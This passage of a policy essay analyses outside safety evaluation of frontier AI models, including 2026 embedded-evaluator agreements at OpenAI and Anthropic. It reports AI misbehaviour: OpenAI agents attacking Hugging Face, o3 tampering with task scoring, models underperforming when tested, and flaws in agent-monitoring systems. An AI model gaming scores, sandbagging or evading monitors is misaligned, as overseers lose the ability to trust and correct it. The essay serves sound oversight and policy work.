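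The experts' agreement adds less support to the race models than it seems to. The Anh Han, who co-wrote the race experiment with Fernández Domingos, also co-wrote the model that Bengio and colleagues cite and is one of the Delphi study's many listed authors. This is no criticism of Han, since few people have worked on the subject for so long. A reader who counts the models, the Delphi study and the international report as three separate confirmations would be counting some of the same ideas more than once.

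### Explanations other than competition

Developers could restrict outside evaluators for several reasons that have little to do with rivals' release dates. Each should produce different evidence than a race between developers would.

Security is a good reason to limit access even for a company with no competitors. A version of a model that never refuses requests would be dangerous if it leaked, and every extra account increases the risk of theft. If security were the main cause, developers would mostly restrict the depth of access and the information they share, and would be willing to give evaluators more days on a secure system. They would become stricter as models became more dangerous, whatever their competitors were doing, and would give more access to evaluators with secure premises. Security could explain why METR and SecureBio had only black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't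 explain the complaints in the Financial Times about time and resources.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from competition, because a secret is valuable mainly when a rival could use it. Bengio and colleagues list competitive advantage, along with intellectual property and security, among the legitimate reasons companies have for saying little about their training data. But a comfortable lead should affect secrecy and haste differently. A developer that is a year ahead has time to wait for a long test, but it also has the most to lose if its methods get out. If a company gave evaluators more time after pulling ahead but still shared little information, competition over release dates would explain the earlier short testing windows, and secrecy would explain the limited sharing.

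A shortage of skilled evaluators could have effects much like those of a race. The same few organisations appear repeatedly in developers' system cards. If three companies launch in the same month, each evaluator has to divide its staff among them, and every model gets less attention even if all three companies offered a month of access. If a shortage were the cause, evaluators would turn down invitations or leave part of their access window unused, and they would be slow to test models already on sale, whereas in a race they would be ready to continue testing when the developer released the model. Bengio and colleagues say that some public institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity. But the testers who complained about OpenAI wanted more time with the models, which suggests that they had enough staff to use it.

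Immature testing methods are a stronger explanation. A manager has little reason to delay a launch for a test that can't give a clear answer, and at present many can't. Bengio and colleagues describe models tuned to sound warm that scored about as well as others on standard benchmarks but had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories. They also describe models that underperform when they are being tested. If weak methods were the main problem, evaluators would reach uncertain conclusions however long they had, and would say they needed better tools or deeper access.

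Several evaluators have suggested that their methods limit what they can find, even with more time. Apollo needed new experiments for Claude Opus 4.6 and couldn't just run its existing ones for longer. OpenAI reports that METR caught o3 tampering with the scoring of one programming task in 5 of 24 attempts. METR saw no sign that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities, but warned that its outputs wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Reliable detection would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning, so spending more days reading outputs wouldn't solve the problem. But weak methods can't explain why testing time was cut from months to days, because the methods available for GPT-4 were no better. Extra time also helped with GPT-4, since testers needed two months to find some of its problems.

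Another possible cause is that developers keep changing a model until just before launch. Training sometimes goes wrong, and late fixes can alter behaviour. Outsiders would then get either a long time with an early version or a short time with the final one, even without close competitors. METR got an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release, and its work on o3 and o4-mini also used earlier checkpoints. The former OpenAI employee's complaint about checkpoints fits this explanation as well.

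But a late final version shortens testing only if the company releases the model as soon as it is finished. OpenAI could have stopped changing o3 and then given all testers another three weeks. Late changes therefore explain why testing starts late, but the company must have another reason not to delay the launch. That reason could be competition from a rival, lost revenue or a promise to investors.

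OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to efficiency. Automated tests can do in a day what once took a team weeks, so less time needn't mean less testing. If efficiency were the full explanation, the number and range of tests would have held steady as the time fell. But Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the eight people described less thorough work with fewer resources. OpenAI could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing the tests it ran on each model and the hours spent on them.

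The testimony best fits competition as the cause, followed by management choice. Executives may want growth for its own sake, or may think that outside tests add little to their own staff's work. They may also believe that releasing models early is good for safety. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI has previously suggested that broad release is one of the better ways to make AI safe, and a company that believed this would release quickly even without a rival. Bonta's accusation about OpenAI's culture is a hostile version of the same explanation.

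If management choice mattered most, companies facing the same rivals would treat evaluators differently, and a company's practice would change when its leaders or policies did. OpenAI's use of tests that involve training a model further is a small example. In April 2025, it answered a complaint that it had skipped these tests on its newest models by saying that no standard required them. Later that year, when the market was no less competitive, it ran such a test on gpt-oss. It had a special reason to, since anyone who downloaded gpt-oss could retrain it, but it found the time when its managers thought the test was necessary.

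The effects of competition and management choice are hard to separate completely, because rivals affect a launch only through the people who decide how to respond to them. A chief executive who fears losing customers to Google may cut a test that another executive would have kept. To show that rivalry caused the cut, an investigator would need to know what the company had planned before the rival acted and who changed the plan. None of the people who have spoken publicly about rushed testing has provided this information.

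## How Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators inside in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to accept embedded evaluators while competing for customers and investors. This suggests that competition does not only reduce cooperation. The episode is the best recent evidence that one developer's pledge can lead another to match it. But the pledges followed a serious accident and came during a political dispute about AI, so rivalry was only one of several pressures.

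### From the July attack to the November agreements

The sequence began in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Mother Jones reports that they had only two days at first and that OpenAI then invited them back twice.

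OpenAI asked the evaluators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The evaluators published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

Three people working on site for six days could do at most 18 days of work, which was far too little to read all the material. The researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The review was independent, but it relied heavily on these agents and covered little more than a week of the incident.

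In another project at OpenAI, METR and Redwood each had one researcher inside the company from 21 July to 11 August to test the system that monitors its agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This pilot started about a week after the attack, but the two sides may well have planned it beforehand, since access to a company's internal code takes time to negotiate. OpenAI had let outsiders in twice before anyone made a public pledge.

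On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI, which he runs, would follow Anthropic. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

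Turning these promises into contracts was harder. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to its internal systems.

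That was 33 days after Amodei's pledge. OpenAI took 65 days, announcing agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

### The terms side by side

The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms. Anthropic set out its terms with METR in a post that Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes at length. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo. Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A contract may still cover points that the table marks "not reported".

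| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Team size | Six | Six | Not reported |
| Models and systems | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected public and unreleased models, including checkpoints | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chain of thought |
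| Records | Broad, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Talking to staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague in the same field | Pre-approved staff, and others once Apollo has informed OpenAI | Pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones |
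| Payment | None, under METR's policy | Not reported | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Developer approves evaluator's staff | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Redaction right | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
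| What may be published | Assessments of risks, incidents and practices, with no veto | Two reports, with limits on what employees said | Results on released models only |

Less is known about OpenAI's other two agreements. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the company trains a model by rewarding it for success. METR can test checkpoints, read records of what the model did, and decide for itself what to investigate first. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring again. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments. It has not been reported how long the work will last, how many people METR will send, or what OpenAI may redact.

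Goodfire will study activity inside OpenAI's models, which would be white-box access, the deepest kind. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who want help monitoring and debugging training, though it also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and notes that The Information reported OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI therefore seems to have given its deepest technical access to the partner whose work least resembles an outside evaluation.

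#### What the evaluators can publish

The rule on internal-only models could make Transluce's public report misleading. If OpenAI's tests caught deception in a released model but missed it in an internal one, Transluce could publish the first result but would have to leave out the second. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company should see them, but customers and most officials would not.

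Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need the system's logs or OpenAI's confirmation to report this. The rule is reasonable because an employee's casual remark may be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the information it is most likely to find embarrassing. Apollo can limit that control by telling readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

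Time and staff also matter. Apollo's six people will provide about 24 months of work in total if they are all full time, compared with less than one month for the on-site review in the summer. Transluce has six weeks, including Christmas and New Year, and calls its project a first step. It intends to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but hasn't settled the details with OpenAI.

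Transluce has some protection if its access turns out to be inadequate. It can ask for more as it works, and it can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives or directly to the Safety and Security Committee. It will also publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Without this kind of record, it was hard to explain why earlier evaluators had so little time.

#### The gaps in Anthropic's terms

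On paper, METR has more freedom at Anthropic than Apollo or Transluce has at OpenAI. Anthropic can't veto publication, and METR can say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. But Anthropic can demand redactions in "narrow" categories, and it has said that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive. If those details fall into the categories, Anthropic could still remove much of the evidence for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are becoming.

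Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture from METR by default, because evaluators may work for other companies. According to Clubic, Anthropic generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. METR's team at Anthropic also has to keep its work from METR colleagues, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This restriction should reassure Anthropic and OpenAI, since METR will be working inside both, but it prevents METR from using what it learns at one company to ask better questions at the other.

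Six people may be too few for the job. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside large banks, though it accepts that the parallel isn't perfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The comparison also fails because a bank can't choose its regulator, while Anthropic invited METR and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement.

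METR is also the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic has three tiers for evaluators. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can still redact. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

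The two companies' terms are therefore more alike than they first appear. Anthropic has given one evaluator very good terms but kept a right of approval over SecureBio. OpenAI has signed with four organisations on more restrictive terms, but Transluce controls the text of its own report, and OpenAI can't remove Apollo's findings merely because they make the company look bad.

### Does OpenAI's access match Altman's promise?

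Transluce says its pilot isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She said conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

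An evaluator who can request only documents they already know about will miss problems that nobody has recorded or that were recorded under an unexpected name. An employee can suggest the right experiment in a few minutes, or mention that a reassuring test result came from a setup the company no longer uses. If the company chooses which employees an evaluator may approach, it will probably include those who know the official account best. They may be the right people to ask, but the evaluator can't easily tell who has been left out.

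OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

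When Anthropic announced its work with Accenture, it also said there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, according to CNBC (2026). But the lack of standards doesn't explain the gap between OpenAI's agreements and Altman's promise. His measure was the access an employee has, and Anthropic offered METR something close to that in October without waiting for an industry standard.

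OpenAI also had proposals from evaluators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved in an accident, recreate the situation in which the models misbehaved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. The page for Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists Apollo's own proposal for "persistent, deep access", published on 1 October.

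Apollo's agreement looks fairly good when measured against METR's list, because it includes models, relevant training data, flagged behaviour and some conversations with staff. METR's own agreement covers only one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed.

A limited pilot can still be a sensible start. OpenAI has to learn how to protect customer data and secrets, and evaluators have to learn which records are useful. A six-week project will reveal practical problems that people drafting a contract can't anticipate. The pilot would be a way to avoid the promise only if OpenAI kept the restrictions after learning how to run such projects. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the agreements but insists that they don't yet meet Altman's commitment.

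### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating these agreements, it dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Balesni and Korbak said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

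Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the July attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that he was fired for his communication with METR, and had given no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

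Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied ever sharing any. Wang warned that other staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders. The three also published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve its ability to monitor models.

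OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement published in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that many of its researchers worked productively with outside organisations. It declined to debate the details publicly because it generally keeps employment matters private.

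The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone who talks to an evaluator every day could break a confidentiality rule without meaning harm, and a company might enforce such a rule more strictly against employees it finds troublesome.

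The dismissals could make outside evaluation less effective, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because evaluators learn less from employees who are unsure which answers could get them fired. Balesni wrote in his posts that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, but such fear would be a natural reaction to the dismissal of METR's main contact.

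An approved list of contacts might help a little here. It restricts evaluators, but it gives the employees on it some assurance that they are allowed to talk. It would help more if OpenAI also told those employees in writing which subjects they could discuss.

Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, so the worst they feared didn't happen. It isn't known whether the dismissals affected the scope of the agreement or the rules on talking to staff.

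### What the evaluators have published so far

The embedded teams' main reports are still to come, but three related projects have already produced results:

| Project | Time inside the company | People | Limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's on-site review at OpenAI | Six days | Three | Apart from exceptions noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing further that was important to the conclusions |
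| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot at OpenAI | 21 July to 11 August | Two | A broad public summary only, with no right to disclose redactions independently |
| METR's review of the pace of research at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | Not reported | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful |

During the monitoring pilot, METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which only a summary is public.

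METR's review at Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows what evaluators can learn from inside a company. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It put the likely range at 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered this figure very uncertain.

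Outsiders couldn't have reached this result by testing only released models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR estimated 1.9 times on the same kind of benchmark index because it included unreleased models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in the Indian Express, says that Anthropic completed training runs for three of these models between July and October. An evaluator who saw each model only in the week before its release would have measured the company's progress months late.

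METR also published a criticism of a public risk report from August. After comparing the report with a private version and other internal data, METR said it "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic probably didn't welcome this criticism, so it is good evidence that METR could reach its own conclusions.

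But readers can't check most of the reasoning behind those conclusions. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of the key findings behind its judgement on risk were redacted. The public therefore has to trust METR more than METR considers ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, so publishing them would make the risks worse. He also said this review began well before Anthropic's pledge and was separate from the new embedded arrangement, which has narrower redaction rights.

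McCandlish's argument is plausible. If a rival could copy Anthropic's methods from METR's report, the report might speed up the race METR was warning about. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. The first report under the new terms should be more informative, because METR will be able to say which redactions it considers unjustified.

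In these three projects, the amount a company hid seems to have depended on the subject as much as on the company. OpenAI allowed a detailed public account of an incident that many people already knew about. It kept most of the monitoring report private, and there is an obvious security reason to do so, since an attacker could use weaknesses in a monitoring system. Anthropic removed data that rivals would find valuable. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that developers are more willing to share embarrassing information than information that helps a competitor.

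### How much of this was due to rivalry

The main evidence that rivalry helped comes from 12 September. OpenAI had already given METR access for specific projects, but Altman's promise of employee-like access went much further, and he made it on the same day as Amodei. It is very unlikely that Altman had been about to announce the same policy anyway. A company that refused would also have looked less careful than its rival at a time when the public was paying attention.

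Both companies also faced pressures other than competition. The July attack led to METR's on-site review before any competitor had made a pledge, and some further access would probably have followed even if none had. McCandlish says Anthropic's work with METR on the pace of research began earlier in the year. Rivalry may therefore have affected the size and timing of the promises more than whether the companies cooperated with evaluators at all.

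Both companies also had a political reason to let evaluators inside. In late September, they signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its four agreements, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise of 12 September, and worries that the company is replacing a demanding pledge with a weaker one.

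California's lawsuit came too late to have caused OpenAI's agreements. The state sued on 16 November, the day OpenAI announced the agreements, but Transluce had published its terms three days earlier and OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising contracts. The state's questions before the suit could still have added to the pressure on OpenAI.

Anthropic had a financial reason to appear trustworthy, because it was preparing for a stock market debut that KSL described as possibly the largest ever. Employees at both companies were also worried. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and she guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of staff at the leading developers. These companies compete for researchers, so a promise of outside scrutiny could have helped them keep staff. If so, that competition would have encouraged cooperation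 with evaluators even if customers did not care about it.

Rivalry also seems to have made the terms more restrictive. Both companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. During the monitoring pilot, OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and kept their devices on the premises. Anthropic withheld its model architecture and separated the embedded METR team from the rest of METR. But these precautions also make cooperation possible, because a company that trusts them can let an evaluator see more.

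As the models of matching predicted, the promise was much easier to match than its terms. Altman publicly matched Amodei's promise in less than a day, but two months later the evaluators at OpenAI still had less freedom to talk to staff than METR had at Anthropic. Outsiders could compare the terms only because Anthropic, Apollo and Transluce had published many of them. Important details, such as the length of METR's stay at Anthropic, are still missing.

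If the need to match one rival's pledge were enough to explain OpenAI's behaviour, other developers should have faced similar pressure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records that Google and Meta had already given METR access to their best internal models in early 2026. Elon Musk's xAI has given METR access to its models and free use of them for evaluations. All three companies also signed the White House Accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The Indian Express reports that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now also called, supported Amodei's call to slow down. This support doesn't show whether the companies have offered evaluators a place inside, or on what terms.

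OpenAI's next agreement with Transluce, planned for early 2027, should help show which explanation is right. If rivalry is raising standards, OpenAI should move closer to Anthropic's terms by letting Transluce talk more freely to staff and publish results on internal models. If the main cause was public anger after July, access is more likely to stop growing once public attention fades. Access could also shrink at both companies if either believes an evaluator has helped a rival.

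## Standards, contracts and funding that protect outside evaluation

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated the terms of their 2026 placements separately with each evaluator, so an evaluator's freedom depended partly on how well it could bargain. NPR describes the balance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess as lopsided. Evaluators, researchers and the European Union have proposed terms that would make evaluators' freedom depend less on bargaining, and a developer could adopt most of them without waiting for its rivals.

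### Twenty business days

The best-known benchmark for testing time comes from the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Developers that sign it agree to give evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives the example that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. This wording is weaker than a requirement, although Charnock and colleagues describe it as one at one point. A developer could therefore defend a shorter period for a routine test, and an evaluator could ask for more time to use a new method.

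Although the figure is only an example, it relieves some of the pressure from release dates. Managers can put four weeks of testing into a launch plan months ahead, when no rival's announcement is making them nervous. An evaluator who gets five days can cite the figure and ask why. So far it has had little visible effect. METR may have had that long with only one model, GPT-5, and OpenAI released it less than a month after the EU published the Code, so the Code probably didn't prompt the longer access.

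The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already passed a full assessment or was on sale before the Code. The new model must raise no materially different danger, score no higher on light benchmarks (apart from minor increases that add no real risk), and have no known feature that would make it riskier. A flagship that clearly beats its predecessor would rarely qualify, but a smaller, cheaper version might, which would save evaluators from spending four weeks on it.

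The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse, since a company could offer terms that no careful evaluator would sign and then report that nobody was available. An honest search could also fail because there are so few qualified evaluators.

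If the connection to the model fails for the first three days of a 20-day window, the evaluator loses 15% of its time. A contract could prevent this by starting the count on the first day that the evaluator's tests run.

### When the model changes during testing

Charnock and colleagues point out that a long window gives the model more time to diverge from the version outsiders tested. The developer could freeze the model for four weeks, but it would then release a model that was a month out of date, which is a disadvantage in a close race.

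Splitting the window would reduce this problem. An evaluator could spend 15 days with an earlier checkpoint, building tests and learning how to get the model's best performance. It could then spend five days repeating the most informative tests on the final version. The developer could keep improving the model for the first three weeks. The UK institute's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 showed that an evaluator with its tests ready can produce useful comparisons quickly.

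The split fails if the last round of training gives the model an ability that nobody prepared to test. A contract could require the testing window to reopen if scores on the repeated tests changed by more than an agreed amount. But the developer would learn of the change only days before launch, when a delay is hardest to accept, so it would probably want a high threshold.

Evaluators can at least help readers see the gap between the tested and released versions of a model. SecureBio asks for versions as close as possible to the released product, including its tools, reasoning settings and safeguards, and for versions without safety training. It publishes which versions it tested and how long it had them, so readers can judge how much the results apply to the model they are using.

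### Protecting engineers' time

Launch deadlines make testing hard even for a developer's own staff. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay on how developers report test results, gives the example of a test planned for ten trials. Infrastructure problems spoil three of them, and because everyone else at the company is ready to launch, the team reports results from five. Halving the number of trials makes the random error about 41% larger. The essay proposes that third parties run the tests reported in system cards, using a fixed method. The launch team would then have less work, but its engineers might still need to help set up the particular tools with which a model performs best.

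Charnock and colleagues suggest a practice from other industries, in which the company being assessed appoints one liaison to manage communication and coordinate the work. The liaison could reserve engineers' time before the launch gets busy, and could also log each request and how long the answer took. That log would be direct evidence on whether launch work crowds out outside evaluation.

A liaison is only useful if engineers have to answer the liaison's questions. A liaison who reports to the launch team may end up shielding the engineers from the evaluator. The arrangement also depends on one person. METR lost its main technical contact at OpenAI when the company dismissed Tomek Korbak. Appointing a deputy would help keep contact going after such a departure.

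Standard terms save time before testing starts. The main set is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. It covers the evaluator's access, conflicts of interest, control over its own methods, reporting, and protection of sensitive information. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum has eight founding members, including METR, SecureBio, Transluce and RAND. The paper also reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. If five developers each worked with all eight members, they would need 40 contracts, but with shared terms the lawyers would negotiate only the exceptions.

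The time that could be saved is long compared with the testing itself. OpenAI announced its first embedded agreements 65 days after Sam Altman's pledge, more than twice the EU's four-week benchmark. The comparison is rough because embedded work is more complicated than an ordinary test, but a company that starts negotiating when its model is nearly finished could easily use up the evaluator's time before anyone signs an agreement.

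AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as Charnock and colleagues quote it, but a developer and an evaluator can disagree about what is sufficient. The early adopters that the forum lists, METR, SecureBio and Transluce, are evaluators, and a developer that dislikes the terms can look for another evaluator who will accept less. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, is less demanding. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members use such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when that is.

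### Sharing a model without handing it over

A developer worried about leaks can use structured access, in which outsiders work on a model through a controlled interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. The evaluator sends a request, such as "train a copy on these 300 examples" or "show me the probability of this answer", and gets back the result. The interface can also record every request.

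Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels so that both sides can describe what they are agreeing to. Each level includes everything in the one before it:

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of the model | Black-box (prompts and replies), with filters on or off | Grey-box (word probabilities and further training), with control over how the model picks words | White-box (full internal state), with direct tests of the filters |
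| Information | Outline of training topics, the standing instructions the model receives, brief statements about internal tests, how well the filters perform | Settings of the released product, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
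| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Decisions to release that depend on the result |

They consider Level 2 clearly feasible for developers because companies have already offered outsiders most of its main components at various times, including further training and word probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown the British and American government institutes details of their safeguards, including the scores their filters assign.

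The time row fits current practice less well, even though Charnock and colleagues base Level 1 partly on what the best companies already do. SecureBio, for example, had less than half of Level 1's time with GPT-5.5. Charnock and colleagues accept that a company may offer different levels of use, information and time. A developer could therefore advertise "Level 2 access" after letting outsiders retrain a model for a week, so an honest label would have to include all three levels.

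Some information can still leak under structured access. Word probabilities, for example, can reveal part of a model's design. Suppose a model's internal state is a list of 8,000 numbers, which it converts into scores for 100,000 possible next words. Each score is a weighted sum of the same 8,000 numbers, so the full lists of scores can vary in only about 8,000 independent ways, however many prompts an outsider tries. Someone who collects slightly more than 8,000 of these lists can therefore work out the size of the internal state. A developer can make this harder by returning only the probability of an answer the evaluator has specified and by limiting the number of requests.

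Evaluators using the interface also can't see which model is answering. A zero-knowledge proof could help by letting a developer prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing anything else about the model. But these proofs and other privacy tools, such as sealed computing environments, are probably still too slow or awkward for routine use on the largest models.

Evaluators also have test questions to protect, because a developer that saw them could train its next model to answer them. The temptation is greater when rivals are close, since a high score is then more valuable. The Code forbids signatories from storing or analysing an evaluator's test runs without permission. SecureBio also shares some of its tasks with nobody. If a model scored 90% on the tasks SecureBio had shared and 70% on equally hard private ones, SecureBio would have reason to suspect that the shared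 tasks had leaked into training.

### Keeping the evaluator independent

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei pledged to embed evaluators at Anthropic, more than 100 people signed an open letter asking every frontier developer to do the same. The signatories of the letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter calls for each company to bring in several organisations with different expertise and give them the same access as its own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff. It says evaluators should control their own reports, and companies should have only a limited time to request redactions, for reasons such as security or customers' privacy.

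To guard against retaliation, the letter's signatories also ask for protection from lawsuits meant to punish an evaluator, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. A company can also retaliate more quietly by not inviting the evaluator back. A contract covering the developer's next three models would make this harder, because the developer would have to publicly break an agreement to get rid of a critic.

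Several signatories lead or work for evaluators, so they have an interest in companies accepting these conditions. The ban on other significant business with developers would also exclude some of their large commercial competitors. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, but customers and governments might set different ones. They might care more about how quickly they can read the findings than about whether an evaluator can work inside the company.

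None of the 2026 placements clearly meets all the conditions, though Anthropic's terms with METR come closest on access.

An evaluator that can't get the access it wants can still insist on the right to disclose this. SecureBio promises to report publicly if it thinks its access was insufficient, and to indicate whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), similarly asks evaluators to set out the limits on how readers should interpret their results. A right to disclose should be among the easiest of the terms discussed here for a developer to accept, since it delays nothing and reveals no secrets. It also makes a short window more embarrassing for the company, which gives it a reason to offer a longer one.

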